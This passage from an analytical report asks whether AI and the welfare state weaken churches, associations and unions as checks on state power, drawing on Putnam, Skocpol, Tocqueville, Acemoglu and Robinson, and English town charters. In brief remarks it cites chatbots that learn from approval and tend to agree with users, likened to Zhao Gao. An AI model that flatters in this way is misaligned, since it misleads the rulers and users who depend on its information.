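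These figures cover everything the churches spent beyond local running costs, including foreign missions, so they only roughly measure help for the poor. They also leave out the Catholic Church. Some churches were glad to hand over the work. According to The Christian Century, private aid collapsed between 1929 and 1931, and even conservative southern clergy called on the federal government to step in.

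Churches do not seem to have lost followers when the New Deal took over some of their welfare work. Religious censuses in 1926 and 1936 recorded a rise in national membership, although the second was incomplete. Gallup found that 73% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1937, and 70% still did in 1999. The steep fall, to 47% in 2020, came two generations after the New Deal and before ChatGPT was released. Black churches organised much of the civil-rights movement in the 1950s and 1960s, when the welfare state was already well established. This is good evidence against the assumption that an institution loses its ability to resist when it loses its administrative work.

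Churches can also take some of the work back. When Congress cut welfare for immigrants in the 1990s, Hungerman found that congregations of one denomination spent 20 to 38 cents more for each dollar withdrawn. In a study of United Methodist churches from 1984 to 2000, Hungerman also found that the expansion of a federal disability programme crowded out some of their charitable spending. Nearly all of this crowding out took place in relatively homogeneous communities, with only modest evidence of it in racially diverse ones.

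### Two accounts of American associations

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a broader decline. He measured membership in each of 32 national associations with local chapters as a share of the people who could have joined. On average, this share roughly doubled between the early 1940s and its peak around 1960, then fell by nearly half by 1997. Surveys showed an even sharper drop in participation, from an average of twelve club meetings a year per American in the mid-1970s to five in 1999.

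Putnam did not think the welfare state was the main cause. He noted that people in the big-spending Scandinavian countries joined more groups and trusted each other more than people in most other rich democracies. He roughly estimated that about half of the American decline came from the replacement of an unusually civic generation by its less active children and grandchildren, and up to a quarter from television and other electronic entertainment. If he was right about television, a private technology can shrink associations without replacing anything they do, just by giving people a pleasant reason to stay at home.

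Theda Skocpol, a sociologist and political scientist, offers the strongest evidence that associations do not simply shrink as the state grows. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003) she identified more than fifty associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1% of American adults, or 1% of men or women if only one sex could join. Most were federations with local, state and national levels, much like the American government. They grew alongside the national state, and often with its help. Farmers formed county farm bureaus to work with advisers partly funded by the federal government. The American Legion, a veterans' association, helped draft the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans money for college and help with mortgages. The Legion's posts then helped veterans claim these benefits.

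The history of fraternal lodges is less encouraging. The historian David Beito estimates that about one American man in three belonged to a lodge in 1920. Many lodges paid for members' sick leave and funerals, and Beito thinks public welfare and commercial insurance both contributed to their decline. State growth can therefore hurt an association that provides the same benefits as the state, and strengthen one that, like the Legion, helps people claim those benefits.

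AI could remove the Legion's advantage. Veterans needed help because government forms were confusing and offices were far away. An AI caseworker that finds everyone who qualifies and completes their claims would help veterans greatly, but it would leave local posts with less to do.

Skocpol also blames associations' leaders for the decline. From the 1960s, many of them found it easier to raise money by post and hire professional staff to lobby in Washington than to run thousands of local branches. Groups run this way often had large mailing lists, but their members did little except send cheques. A technology can therefore weaken an association by making members less necessary to its leaders, even if the members still want to take part.

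### Soft despotism

Tocqueville thought that a democracy might lose its freedom through comfort. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild, all-providing power above a crowd of equal people, each absorbed in family and friends. It looks after their safety, pleasures and work until it could almost spare them "all the trouble of living". The citizens gradually stop using their will, so the power doesn't have to break it. Later writers called this soft despotism.

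Tocqueville expected that the more a government does in place of associations, the less practice people would have in working together, and the more they would need the government. That would make crowding out hard to reverse. The churches that responded to the welfare cuts of the 1990s are evidence against this, but they still had congregations, buildings and treasurers. An association that had lost all of these would find it much harder to start again.

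Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from a group that runs fellowships for technologists, applies the idea to AI. Tocqueville worried separately about a state that managed people's affairs and a majority whose opinions nobody dared to contradict. The essay argues that an AI assistant could combine the two, privately and one person at a time. Its example is an invented journalist, Elena, who starts by asking an assistant to summarise documents and ends up letting it shape her stories. Her rivals use the same assistant, so they all reach the same view. The story is a plausible account of how a habit forms, but the essay has no data on how often this happens.

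The essay recommends tools that leave people more capable. It accepts that who owns and regulates the models are real questions, but treats them as a distraction from this problem. That seems wrong, because the danger depends heavily on whether there are several independent suppliers and whether the state controls them. Tocqueville's mild power was a government, and nobody could switch to another, whereas someone who dislikes one company's assistant can try a different one.

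American courts generally cannot make a priest reveal a confession, but no comparable privilege protects a conversation with a chatbot. If people take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a priest, they leave a record that the government may be able to demand from the company.

### The claim that AI destroys institutions

The law professors Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go much further than the Cosmos Institute, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the norms and practices of a whole field, such as law or journalism, rather than particular organisations. By this definition, a newspaper could make money for years after journalism had died as an institution.

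Hartzog and Silbey argue first that AI undermines expertise, because people who hand over their work stop learning how to do it. There is some evidence for this. In an earlier draft, they cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. But the workers were judging their own effort, and the survey did not measure whether their organisations got worse at anything. Hartzog and Silbey also argue in the draft that AI can only draw on what already exists and rarely produces original ideas, but this claim is out of date now that AI systems find new mathematical proofs.

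Their second charge is that AI cuts out the arguments and second thoughts through which organisations correct their mistakes. They support this mainly with reasoning and examples. One is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Another is an automated system that falsely accused about 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud. The Dutch case shows how much harm automation can do when people cannot get a fair hearing, but not that the harm is unavoidable. Human judgement can also be unfair, as it was with Dakar's property officials.

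The third charge, that AI isolates people, matters most for churches and clubs. Hartzog and Silbey argue that time spent with a chatbot for comfort or company replaces time with other people, and that clubs, congregations and town meetings depend on the trust people build by dealing with each other. They rely heavily on Putnam, whose figures show that associations can decline but end before 2000, so they cannot show AI's effect.

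Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the argument that AI destroys institutions doesn't specify what AI is being compared with. The dispute resolution blog Indisputably reproduces his summary in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, where he asks "relative to what?" Universities and courts already fall well short of their ideals. Someone with a legal problem and no money may have to choose between a chatbot and no help at all. The same may be true of a lonely person who belongs to no church or club.

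Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the law site Jotwell, is more sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey. He calls isolation probably their most indisputable charge. But he thinks trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were failing long before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. The isolation charge may well prove correct, but it is very much open to dispute because hardly anyone has measured the effect.

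### Who turns to AI for advice, company and faith

A substantial minority of Americans use AI for things they might once have taken to a friend, a pastor or an association. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May that 27% of internet-using adults used AI for emotional or social purposes. Among these users, 30% had used it to explore legal matters and 26% to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. One in five (about one in twenty of all internet-using adults) said it sometimes seemed more reliable or supportive than friends or family, and only 6% said it seemed to discourage them from talking to other people.

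*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), gives lower numbers. One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Most people saw no effect on their relationships. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because they asked different questions and Pew's sample represents all adults.

People worry more about others than about themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of adults in another May survey expected AI to weaken human bonds. This public forecast is weak evidence that the bonds are weakening.

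The religious use of AI is easy to exaggerate. National Public Radio describes people who use AI for spiritual reasons as "a small but devoted group" (DeRose, *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, 2026). In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of respondents said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (Church Times, *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul*, 2025). But in a November 2025 survey, 30% of adults and 44% of millennials agreed that AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) by Barna, a research company that specialises in American churches.

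So far, practising Christians seem to use AI more than those who have drifted away, which might not be the case if AI were replacing churches. Barna found that 44% of practising Christians often used AI in their personal lives, compared with 29% of non-practising Christians. About a third of practising Christians had asked it for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. They may be using it to prepare for a study group, which supports the church, or asking it questions they used to ask the pastor, in which case AI slowly takes over part of the pastor's work. Many seem to fear the latter, since 72% were concerned about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders.

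None of these surveys measured whether people who use AI leave their church or go to fewer meetings. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the style of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more. A better test would give some people free access to an assistant, withhold it from others, and count how often each group went to meetings over several years.

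### Cheaper to run, easier to leave

AI could also help associations. A small charity spends much of its volunteers' time on newsletters, accounts and grant applications. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals, including grant writers and managers, writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Current models are much better than the one tested. Churches have begun to benefit too. Barna reports that 41% of pastors use AI to prepare Bible study.

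Some evidence also suggests that AI can help members agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that reads a small group's opinions and drafts a statement they might all accept. In their 2024 study, with more than 5,000 British participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after using it. The participants were strangers discussing public questions for a short time, so it is less clear that the system would help a union whose members disagree about a strike that could cost them their wages.

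Cheaper administration may not be enough to sustain an association if AI also provides what its members pay for. Suppose a tenants' association spends $24,000 a year on a part-time organiser and an office, and charges annual dues of $60. It needs 400 members to break even. If AI cuts its costs to $6,000, it needs only 100, so smaller groups can survive. But if a free chatbot gives tenants the same advice, they may be willing to pay only $15, and the association needs 400 members again. Groups that people join for advice are therefore at the greatest risk. Choirs, congregations and sports clubs should gain more, because AI can do their paperwork but cannot easily replace the company of other members.

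Making organising easier can also produce weaker organisations. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that social media let protesters fill a square in days, without first learning how to make decisions together. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and loudspeakers. That work built an organisation that could also negotiate and change tactics, and a government could see that it could. If AI had arranged the buses, the same crowd might have come, but with a much weaker organisation behind it. An association that uses software as its secretary, treasurer and researcher might also have the problem Skocpol found in mailing-list groups, which had an impressive output but few people who knew each other.

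### Subsidiarity

The Catholic principle of subsidiarity holds that higher authorities should support smaller bodies and not replace them. Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of it in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical, or papal letter, on the economy. He wrote that the decline of associations had left virtually only individuals and the state, which harmed the state too by overloading it with work. He called it an injustice to assign to a higher body what a lesser one can do for itself.

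Pius had practical reasons to care about subsidiarity. Later that month, Mussolini's government dissolved Catholic youth groups in Italy. But subsidiarity protects an association only if the association can choose its own leaders, and a government could praise the principle without allowing that. Austria's authoritarian constitution of 1934 drew on the encyclical's plan for self-governing occupational groups, while the regime banned the free unions and set up one it controlled, which was capture in this report's terms.

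In *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, Leo XIV restates the principle of subsidiarity (paragraphs 68 to 72) and applies it to AI. He argues that the state should step in when necessary but not permanently take over the responsibilities of families and associations, and that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. On this view, federal relief in the 1930s was justified because the churches could not meet the need, but it would have been better if it had left them a continuing role.

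In the digital world, Leo writes in paragraph 71, "the highest level is not the State" but the large economic and technological companies that set the conditions of everyday life. They decide who gets access, what people see and what economic opportunities they have. Subsidiarity therefore requires these companies to accept independent checks, open their algorithms to scrutiny, share access to data fairly and give people a way to challenge decisions.

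Companies may have the highest authority over many everyday decisions, as when payment companies drove games off online shops, but the state can overrule them wherever it is willing to use force. A platform that can ruin a small business still has no power to arrest its owner, and governments in Beijing and Washington have shown that they can punish large technology companies.

Under paragraph 72, states and international institutions should make fair rules so that local communities, schools, religious bodies and associations have a voice in decisions about work, services and data. According to the four premises, however, the state is the main threat to these same bodies. A voice alone also does not make them independent, as members, money and authority do, since a ministry can consult a church and then do as it likes.

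A ministry that introduces an AI caseworker could let a union or a parish represent claimants, see the reasons for decisions and appeal against them. The ministry would save slightly less money, but people would still have a reason to join a union.

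## Whether AI strengthens the state's rivals or becomes a new intermediary

Like governments, companies, associations and criminals can use AI, and many of them can adopt it faster than a ministry can. If they gain more from it than the government does, the state could become weaker and its rivals stronger, the opposite of what the four premises imply. AI itself might also become an intermediary between the state and the individual, taking the role that a parish or a tenants' association used to have.

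### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and provide services, and a society strong enough to control that state. They call a state that overwhelms society a "despotic Leviathan" and one that cannot keep order an "absent Leviathan". Under an absent Leviathan, people live with violence or with a "cage of norms", which MIT News explains as the restrictive social arrangements that a society without a state uses to limit violence.

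The corridor lies between these two outcomes. Robinson told Prospect that inside it the state keeps trying to control society and society keeps pushing back, so both keep running but stay in the same place, like Alice and the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2023) turns this into a formal model. An elite invests in state capacity, while society invests in its ability to act collectively. The two sides compete, and luck also affects who wins. A small increase in either side's capacity is therefore likely to change the result only if the contest is close. A side that is far behind has little reason to invest, so it falls further behind, and the country settles into either despotism or a weak state. When the sides are evenly matched, both keep investing and both become strong.

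The model implies that the same technology could have opposite effects in different countries. If AI gives a government a sudden advantage, civic groups that were almost as powerful have good reason to try to catch up, perhaps by hiring lawyers or buying AI of their own. Groups that were already far behind may give up. China's experience is therefore a poor guide to what AI will do in the United States.

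A reviewer in Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that Acemoglu and Robinson do not sufficiently define "society". This is a serious gap for this question, because a society might be strong because it has strong unions and churches or because its individuals are well equipped, but only the first kind has strong intermediate institutions.

### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as most skilled people, could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

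On the despotic side, they share Rozenshtein's concern about perfect enforcement. One of their examples is Tesla's 2022 recall of about 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and a police officer can overlook it. The regulator ended the practice in all of those cars by getting Tesla to change its software.

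The state could become absent if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than the government does. They could use it to build complicated financial structures, create false identities, or generate more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race", because a government can regulate only what it can see. Electronic payments, for example, made much of the economy easier for governments to see, while cryptocurrencies gave some people a new way to hide money. A government that loses this race may also lose legitimacy, as people turn to private groups for what it no longer provides.

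A state could become harder for some people to avoid while becoming easier for others. In 2025 ICE was acquiring new software and expanding its arrests, which was making the American state harder to avoid for someone without a visa. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May of that year, which was probably making it easier to hide income.

Intermediaries could also decline even if individuals gain power. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI agents that would learn a citizen's preferences and represent them to the government, and ask whether elected representatives might become obsolete. These agents could file a million well-argued appeals, but a ministry could settle each one separately. A strike still needs people who trust each other enough to give up their wages together.

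### The argument for a weaker state

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that the default outcome was a weaker state. His argument has five steps.

1. Transaction costs, such as those of bargaining and monitoring, shape institutions. A company hires staff when outside contractors are too hard to monitor, and governments took on tasks that private bargaining handled badly.
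2. AI changes these costs, so institutions that suited the old costs stop working well.
3. Constitutional limits bind governments more tightly than private bodies.
4. The most intrusive monitoring therefore moves into private hands.
5. Private bodies also adopt AI faster, so liberal governments weaken relative to the rest of society.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's third essay, Hammond imagines where this could lead if the US government barely adapts. Neighbourhoods run their own surveillance networks, private arbitrators with AI judges replace many courts, and by the 2040s some cities have become company towns. This future has plenty of intermediaries, but most serve customers or tenants rather than members.

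The first two steps fit the history of direct rule fairly well, but they leave open which side will gain. Hammond cites Mastrorocco and Teso's research on American railways, in which easier monitoring made the federal government larger, and accepts that AI could make bureaucracies grow or shrink. He also says that in New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, which moved control from a public commission to private apps. But the commission regulates the apps too. In 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars, and the commission then set minimum pay for their drivers, using trip records the apps must provide.

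The third step is broadly right about the US Constitution, which mostly restrains government. Hammond imagines a nearly perfect AI lie detector, which the government could not force on a suspect but an employer might use secretly on staff. But legislatures can restrain private bodies too. The 1988 law he mentions bans most private employers from using lie detectors, but exempts government employers. European data-protection law also applies to companies.

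Even where private bodies do most of the monitoring, as the fourth step predicts, the state does not necessarily lose power. It can buy the information they collect, as US agencies do from data brokers, or demand it.

The fifth step depends on how fast governments adopt AI. The first US federal inventory, in 2023, listed over 1,000 AI uses, according to Bullock and colleagues, and the 2025 inventory listed 3,611. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting. Governments can also buy AI instead of building it. The defence department has bought access to the same leading models that companies use, and when one supplier refused its terms, it turned to others. The parts of the state that arrest people and fight wars have adopted AI quickly, so they do not show the kind of weakness Hammond had in mind.

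He forecast overwhelmed regulators and collapsing tax audits for 2032 to 2035, so it's too early to judge those predictions. He also expected a global rush to nationalise computing power between 2024 and 2027, which would have strengthened states, but private companies still own most of the computing power behind the leading models.

The American state has lost some capacity since 2023, largely because its leaders chose to cut it. Critics writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute think that speculation about AGI influenced the Department of Government Efficiency's cuts. One of them asked someone close to the project whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary. A government can therefore weaken itself by expecting too much of AI, even if its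 rivals gain nothing.

The same critics also doubt the despotic outcome. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a single vast AI system could carry out a government's work, but officials must constantly choose between aims that no common measure can rank. In the 1930s, for example, the agency that ran public works had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Better AI could set out that choice more clearly, but somebody would still have to make it. Lower officials could also slant their reports to get favorable results from the model that processes them. Under authoritarian rule, people who fear punishment hide their dissent, which leaves the software few examples to learn from. These are good reasons to expect imperfect control from the top, but they do not show that cities, churches or unions would gain any control the ruler lacks.

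### Asking a chatbot about the government

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has reportedly called AI a "giant acid vat" that dissolves mediating institutions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he expects AI itself to become a form of government. The available evidence is about a smaller change: people asking a chatbot for help they used to get from a person.

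Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, describe AI as "a new intermediary layer" between citizens and governments. In many poorer countries, people who need a permit or a benefit already rely on go-betweens, such as an accountant or a cybercafé employee who knows the procedure. Chatbots are starting to do this work. In an Australian survey, 21% of respondents said they had used generative AI to find information about government services. In Google's data on American use of its AI tools, the share of use devoted to government services and civic duties is nearly twenty times the share of time people spend on them.

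Jordan and colleagues at the World Bank tested how well this works in 166 countries. They asked four chatbots about 20 services, such as renewing an identity card or contesting a tax bill, and scored how specific and well sourced the answers were. They also sent AI agents to find the official page for getting a birth certificate and go as far as the login screen. The chatbots' average score was higher than the agents' in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points out of 10. In Saudi Arabia, the chatbots scored 8.73 and the agents 3.61.

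The two scores measure different things, so the exact gap means little. The agents also connected from the United States, and some websites may treat foreign visitors differently. But the pattern suggests that AI is currently much better at explaining a public service than at accessing it on someone's behalf.

Some barriers are deliberate, since government websites block automated visitors to prevent fraud and attacks. Jordan and colleagues suggest that governments could keep registers of approved agents and let citizens authorise one to act for them. They want the reviews to be automatic and follow clear rules, so that officials cannot use approval as a veto. The risk is real, because a ministry with such a register could remove an assistant for filing too many appeals.

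A government can also offer its own assistant, as Ukraine is doing with Diia.AI. A citizen who uses it deals directly with the state, even if the assistant looks much like a private chatbot.

### Power over what a ruler reads

AI can also stand between rulers and their own officials. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls it "chancellorization" when a ruler keeps the formal right to decide but practical power passes to whoever filters the ruler's information and drafts the decisions. Niu takes the idea from three episodes in Chinese history.

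At the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. He later punished the officials who had called it a deer, and the rest became terrified of him. Niu compares this to chatbots that learn from human approval and so tend to agree with their users.

Tang emperors asked palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. An AI search tool similarly selects a few documents to summarise.

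The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to rule alone, but the paperwork was too much for one person. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could always write a different reply, but approving the draft was much easier. An official with a fluent AI draft and fifty more cases to finish is in the same position.

Niu looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country put more public services online, it was less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures. A rise of 0.1 on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded failure that year. This could mean that well-organised administrations keep failures from becoming public, but Niu accepts that they may just have fewer failures. The evidence is weak because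 there are only 80 observations, the main estimate misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the index measures online services rather than officials' use of AI.

Niu's modern examples include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Niu argues that automation kept the Cabinet from knowing about the harm. But the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the people who prepared the original proposal to the Cabinet had left out advice that the scheme would need new legislation.

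The comparison with Zhao Gao is useful but incomplete, because he wanted power for himself, whereas a program that ranks reports reflects the aims its developers and operators gave it and the mistakes they made. If a minister depends on such a program, power passes mainly to the contractor or department that controls its settings. This weakens the minister without giving citizens any new protection.

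### Is an AI assistant an intermediate institution?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. A system qualifies if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to adapt to it and cannot easily get around it. One of the paper's examples is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account.

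A traffic light arguably passes this test too, because the test identifies things that have power over people, whether or not they can act independently. The scheme also has no separate category for civic bodies. It assigns universities and charities to one of the other actors according to who funds them and whom they answer to, which leaves out the independence that makes them intermediaries.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning it comes from the people and institutions that use it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. After protests, ministers abandoned the grades within days. Unlike a school or an examiners' union, the algorithm could not fight the decision in court or in the newspapers.

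An AI assistant does not meet this report's definition of an intermediate institution either. Its users are not members, because they do not meet one another or choose its leaders. The company that runs it owns its computers and money. It can refuse requests, as Claude did at the US public health agency, and a refusal might sometimes protect a person from an official. But the developer trained it to refuse and can train the next version to comply. The intermediary is therefore the company. That might change if an AI system could own property and nobody could retrain it without its consent, which would require a very different legal system.

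Replacing human go-betweens with a few AI assistants could also make it easier for the state to control the advice people get. Suppose a government wants fewer people to learn that they can appeal against a benefit decision. It would struggle to silence thousands of accountants, union advisers and cybercafé employees. If most claimants ask one of three assistants, it needs to pressure only three companies. Those companies are better able than a cybercafé to fight the government in court, but they also have much more business to lose.

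### Who can order a change

Whether an assistant strengthens the state or its rivals depends on who owns the computing power, whose data it uses and who can order changes to it. A union and a ministry could use the same model with very different results.

| Arrangement | Computing power | Data | Who can order a change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry runs its own assistant | The state or its contractor | Government records | The minister | Direct rule |
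| A company offers a public assistant | The company or its cloud provider | Users' conversations | The company, and the government if it has the legal power | A corporate intermediary, which the state may capture |
| A union rents a company's model | The company or its cloud provider | Members' records, often on the supplier's computers | Mostly the company | A union that depends on its supplier |
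| A union runs a model it has downloaded | The union | Members' records on its own computers | The union | A stronger civic intermediary |

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer or the government later wants to change it, although it will gradually fall behind newer ones. How many associations can afford to run one depends on how small models compare with large ones. Critics at the Knight First Amendment Institute point out that power will be less centralised if small models can do much of the work of large ones. If large models keep a decisive lead, most unions and churches will have to rent access to them.

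Data can give an intermediary bargaining power even if it owns little computing power. American states have kept some control over elections because they hold the voter rolls. A union that keeps its own case files can switch AI suppliers, but may find it hard to leave if the files exist only in the supplier's system.

The power to order changes to a model probably matters most, because it can override ownership. China's technology companies own many of the computers that run their models, but that does not protect their users if the Party tells the companies what to change. In the United States, the government has punished Anthropic for its limits on Claude but has not forced the company to remove them. If a court upheld an order to remove them under the Defense Production Act, American AI companies would be in much the same position as Chinese ones, whoever owned the data centres.

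## Whether intermediate institutions check concentrated power

The fourth premise is that intermediate institutions check concentrated power. A union that runs its own model is better off than one that rents one, but a strong union does not necessarily restrain a government. If the premise is false, losing provinces, churches and unions might still make life worse, but it would remove few constraints on a ruler.

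### From nobles to associations

Montesquieu thought that a king could rule lawfully only if intermediate powers, such as the nobility and the clergy, stood between him and his subjects. Levy explains that these bodies had both the power and a motive to resist. A noble's honour came partly from his family and his office, so he might defend his position even when obedience was safer. Montesquieu considered the nobles' privileges "odious in themselves" but valued them because nobles who defended their own rank also defended the law.

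In 1771 the Crown dissolved the Parlement of Paris, whose judges had obstructed it. Tocqueville admired how all of them accepted losing their positions without giving in, and how other judges and lawyers refused to cooperate. A new king restored the court in 1774. But the judges had also defended the tax privileges of the rich, and Tocqueville called their political role "a great evil which limited a greater one".

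Tocqueville did not expect hereditary privilege to survive in a society of equals, where each citizen alone is too weak to resist anybody. In the United States he saw associations taking the nobles' place, because a large group of citizens with shared funds and a newspaper could be as hard to ignore as a nobleman.

Levy doubts that voluntary associations are strong enough to check concentrated power. A judge of the Parlement stood to lose his rank, whereas a member of a hiking club can join another club. People who join and leave groups easily may not risk much for any of them. Levy suspects that resistance needs deeper attachments, such as those to a church, a province or a language.

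Liberals have also disagreed about whether groups deserve this trust. Levy describes two liberal traditions that both want individuals to be free. "Pluralists" mainly fear the central state and see groups as protection against it, while "rationalists" mainly fear priests, local bosses and family elders, and look to the state for protection against them.

### Four ways to restrain a ruler

The most direct way for an intermediate institution to check power is to withhold cooperation. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who led Norway's government under German occupation, ordered teachers to join a new organisation that his party controlled. Most refused in writing. Police arrested about 1,000 and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others held out. Quisling could not run the schools without teachers, and he gave up the plan later that year.

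An institution can also reveal facts. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the Catholic Church recorded arrests and disappearances, and its lawyers filed thousands of petitions on behalf of missing people. Judges rejected nearly all of them. But in 1978 an informant told the Church about bodies in an old lime kiln at Lonquén. They were the remains of 15 men whom police had arrested five years earlier. The dictatorship lasted until 1990, and the Church's files then helped a truth commission establish what had happened.

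Organising opposition takes many people. Poland's Solidarity began as a trade union in 1980 and had nearly 10 million members a year later. The government banned it under martial law, but it survived underground, negotiated partly free elections in 1989 and won all but one of the seats it could contest.

Finally, an intermediate institution can shelter dissenters. In East Germany, Protestant churches were among the few places where critics of the government could meet. Prayer meetings at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig grew into the marches of October 1989. The shelter was imperfect, because the secret police had informers among the clergy.

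These examples all come from resistance that at least partly succeeded, so they show that intermediate institutions can check concentrated power, but not how often they do. Broader comparisons are more useful for estimating how often.

### English towns and the Crown

In twelfth-century England, royal sheriffs collected taxes and enforced the law, and merchants were unhappy with their service. Some towns agreed to pay the king more each year in return for a charter, called a Farm Grant, that let them collect their own taxes and choose their own judges. Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2017), in *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*, traced 554 towns from the Norman Conquest to 1832. By 1348, 90 of them had a Farm Grant. Of these, 71% had their own seats in Parliament, compared with 14% of the other towns. Among otherwise similar towns, the difference was about 40 percentage points,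 according to the American Economic Association's summary, *The economic origins of self-governance* (2022).

The king invited self-governing towns to parliament because he needed their help to raise extra money for wars, which he could not easily collect in a town that ran its own tax office. In 39 of these towns, the charter also restricted the entry of royal officials, and 87% of those had seats in parliament, compared with 59% of the other self-governing towns. *Window of Opportunity*, a study of war and the origins of parliaments, contrasts European rulers with Chinese emperors, who already had a bureaucracy that collected taxes and so had no such reason to bring merchants into their councils when they went to war.

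Self-governing towns later used their position against the Crown. From the sixteenth century, kings tried to install friendly town councils, often through the charters that set out how a town was governed. Among towns with a charter granted by 1660, 42% had one that gave the king strong influence over local appointments, but this share was 22 percentage points lower for towns with a medieval Farm Grant than for others. When the Civil War began in 1642, 23% of the self-governing towns raised volunteers for Parliament, compared with under 2% of the rest. In December 1831, their members of Parliament were about 16 percentage points more likely than those from other towns to vote for the Great Reform Act, which widened the right to vote.

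A port might have obtained both a charter and a seat in Parliament because it was rich. To check this, Angelucci and colleagues looked at towns that belonged to local lords, who rarely granted self-government. A good position for trade made a seat more likely in the king's towns but not in the lords' towns. They also found 17 self-governing towns that later lost trade because a harbour silted up or mills blocked a river. These towns still behaved like the other self-governing towns in 1642 and 1831.

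This is good evidence, although kings did not grant charters at random. The Civil War result is the least secure part. It rests on 30 towns whose volunteers were important enough for Parliament to discuss, and about three quarters of the self-governing towns are not among them. Self-government made open resistance more likely, but most self-governing towns did not openly resist.

Montesquieu believed that the English had abolished all their intermediate powers and would be among the most enslaved peoples on earth if they ever lost their liberty. He seems to have overlooked the towns, which were also intermediate powers.

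Towns in France and Spain had also won some self-government, but it did much less to restrain the king than in England. Angelucci and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to who ran the towns. Local nobles and military families had strong control over French and Spanish town offices, and kings secured their loyalty with tax-collecting posts and exemptions. Each town then had more to gain from a private deal than from defending a national assembly. In England, a broader group of merchants governed the towns, which made such deals harder. A town's formal autonomy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will resist, because a small ruling group can trade that autonomy for favors.

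### Civil society and the survival of democracies

Modern data allow a test across many countries. Of the 204 spells of democracy between 1900 and 2010, 83 ended in breakdown. The Varieties of Democracy project asks experts how widely people in each country take part in voluntary organisations and how free those organisations are from state control. Political scientists used these ratings to compare democracies with similar incomes, growth rates and histories of military rule.

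Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the risk of democratic breakdown in any year was 68% lower, or 63% lower after allowing for errors in the experts' ratings. The average risk was about 1.9% a year, so a fall of 63% would reduce it to about 0.7%. By comparison, a democracy with an income of $4,000 per person had a 49% lower risk than one with $2,000. Strong political parties also seemed to reduce the risk, but the estimated reduction shrank from 45% to 14% after allowing for rating errors.

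These effects are large, but they don't show how much a country would gain by founding more clubs. Participation seldom changed much within a country, so the result comes almost entirely from differences between countries, and some other lasting difference between them could explain part of it. The low end of the scale also describes organisations under state control, so the ratings partly measure how restrained the government already is. Participation also gave no clear protection against breakdown through civil war.

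The same political scientists looked for signs that active associations are dangerous where parties are weak, as some historians of the 1920s and 1930s have argued. They found none in the full sample of 204 spells of democracy, though an average across that many cases can miss a disastrous exception.

### German clubs and the Nazi Party

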